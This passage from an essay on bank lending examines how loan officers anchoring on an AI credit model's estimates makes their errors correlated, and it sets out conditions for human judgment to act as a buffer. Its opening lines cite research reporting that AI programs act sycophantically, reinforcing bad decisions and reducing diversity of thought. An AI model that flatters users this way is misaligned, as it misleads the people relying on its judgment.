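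Working with a model can also make people think more alike. *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reports on research showing that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought, which poses a risk to banks' culture and governance.

A simple calculation shows why a bank might not notice. Suppose loan officers at ten banks independently estimate a hotel's chance of default. The true figure is 8%, and their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of four percentage points. Each officer then sees a model's estimate of 2% and moves halfway towards it.

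| | Officers working alone | Officers who move halfway to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 8% | 5% |
| Typical error of one officer | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Typical error of the ten officers' average | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |

Each officer becomes slightly more accurate, so each bank has a reason to encourage its staff to follow the model. But the average of the ten estimates becomes much less accurate, because the officers now share the model's mistake. The calculation assumes that the officers' own errors are independent and centred on the truth. If they all read the same optimistic forecast, their errors would already be similar, so the model would do less harm.

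Lenders that stop using human judgment may also find it hard to restore. The officers the Zhejiang lender hired in 2023 were not those who had made its decisions before 2021. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the earlier staff would have done better, but they found that officers added less value in industries where they had little experience.

### Conditions for a human buffer

A person can correct a shared error only with information that the models lack. The suppliers who knew customers without public accounts had such information, and the banks near small firms probably did in 2008. People have less of this information as models take in more data, as happened with companies that had social media pages. They also have less if lenders stop meeting borrowers, as US subprime lenders had largely done before 2007. A bank could protect an officer's independence by having them record their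 own estimate before they see the model's. It could then also check later which estimate was closer.

Officers need the authority to act on what they know. Some suppliers in the slider trial normally had to follow the recommended limit exactly, and others needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. But authority can do harm if the bank rewards the wrong thing. In July 2024, the Zhejiang lender began explicitly counting the default rate on officers' past loans when judging their performance. Soft information then improved profits more, and most of the factors that suggested poor incentives did less harm. But complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

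People with the authority to approve loans can also do little without money to lend, and many fintech lenders ran short of it in March 2020. Relationship banks in Italy had extra capital for bad times, which their customers had helped to pay for.

Time is the hardest condition to meet in a fast crisis. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would need more than 60 officers to interview every applicant for half an hour. An overlay takes far less work, but even a quick meeting of managers to agree on one may be too slow for a market where prices can collapse within minutes.

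Finally, people need practice while the model is still working well. A lender with 100,000 applications a year could send a random 5% of them to officers. That would take about 2,500 hours of interviews, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs, and would let the lender regularly compare its staff with its model. But a team that small could not take over the other 95% in a recession. The lender would have to decide in advance which applicants the officers should see first, such as those in the industries where the model's data are most out of date.
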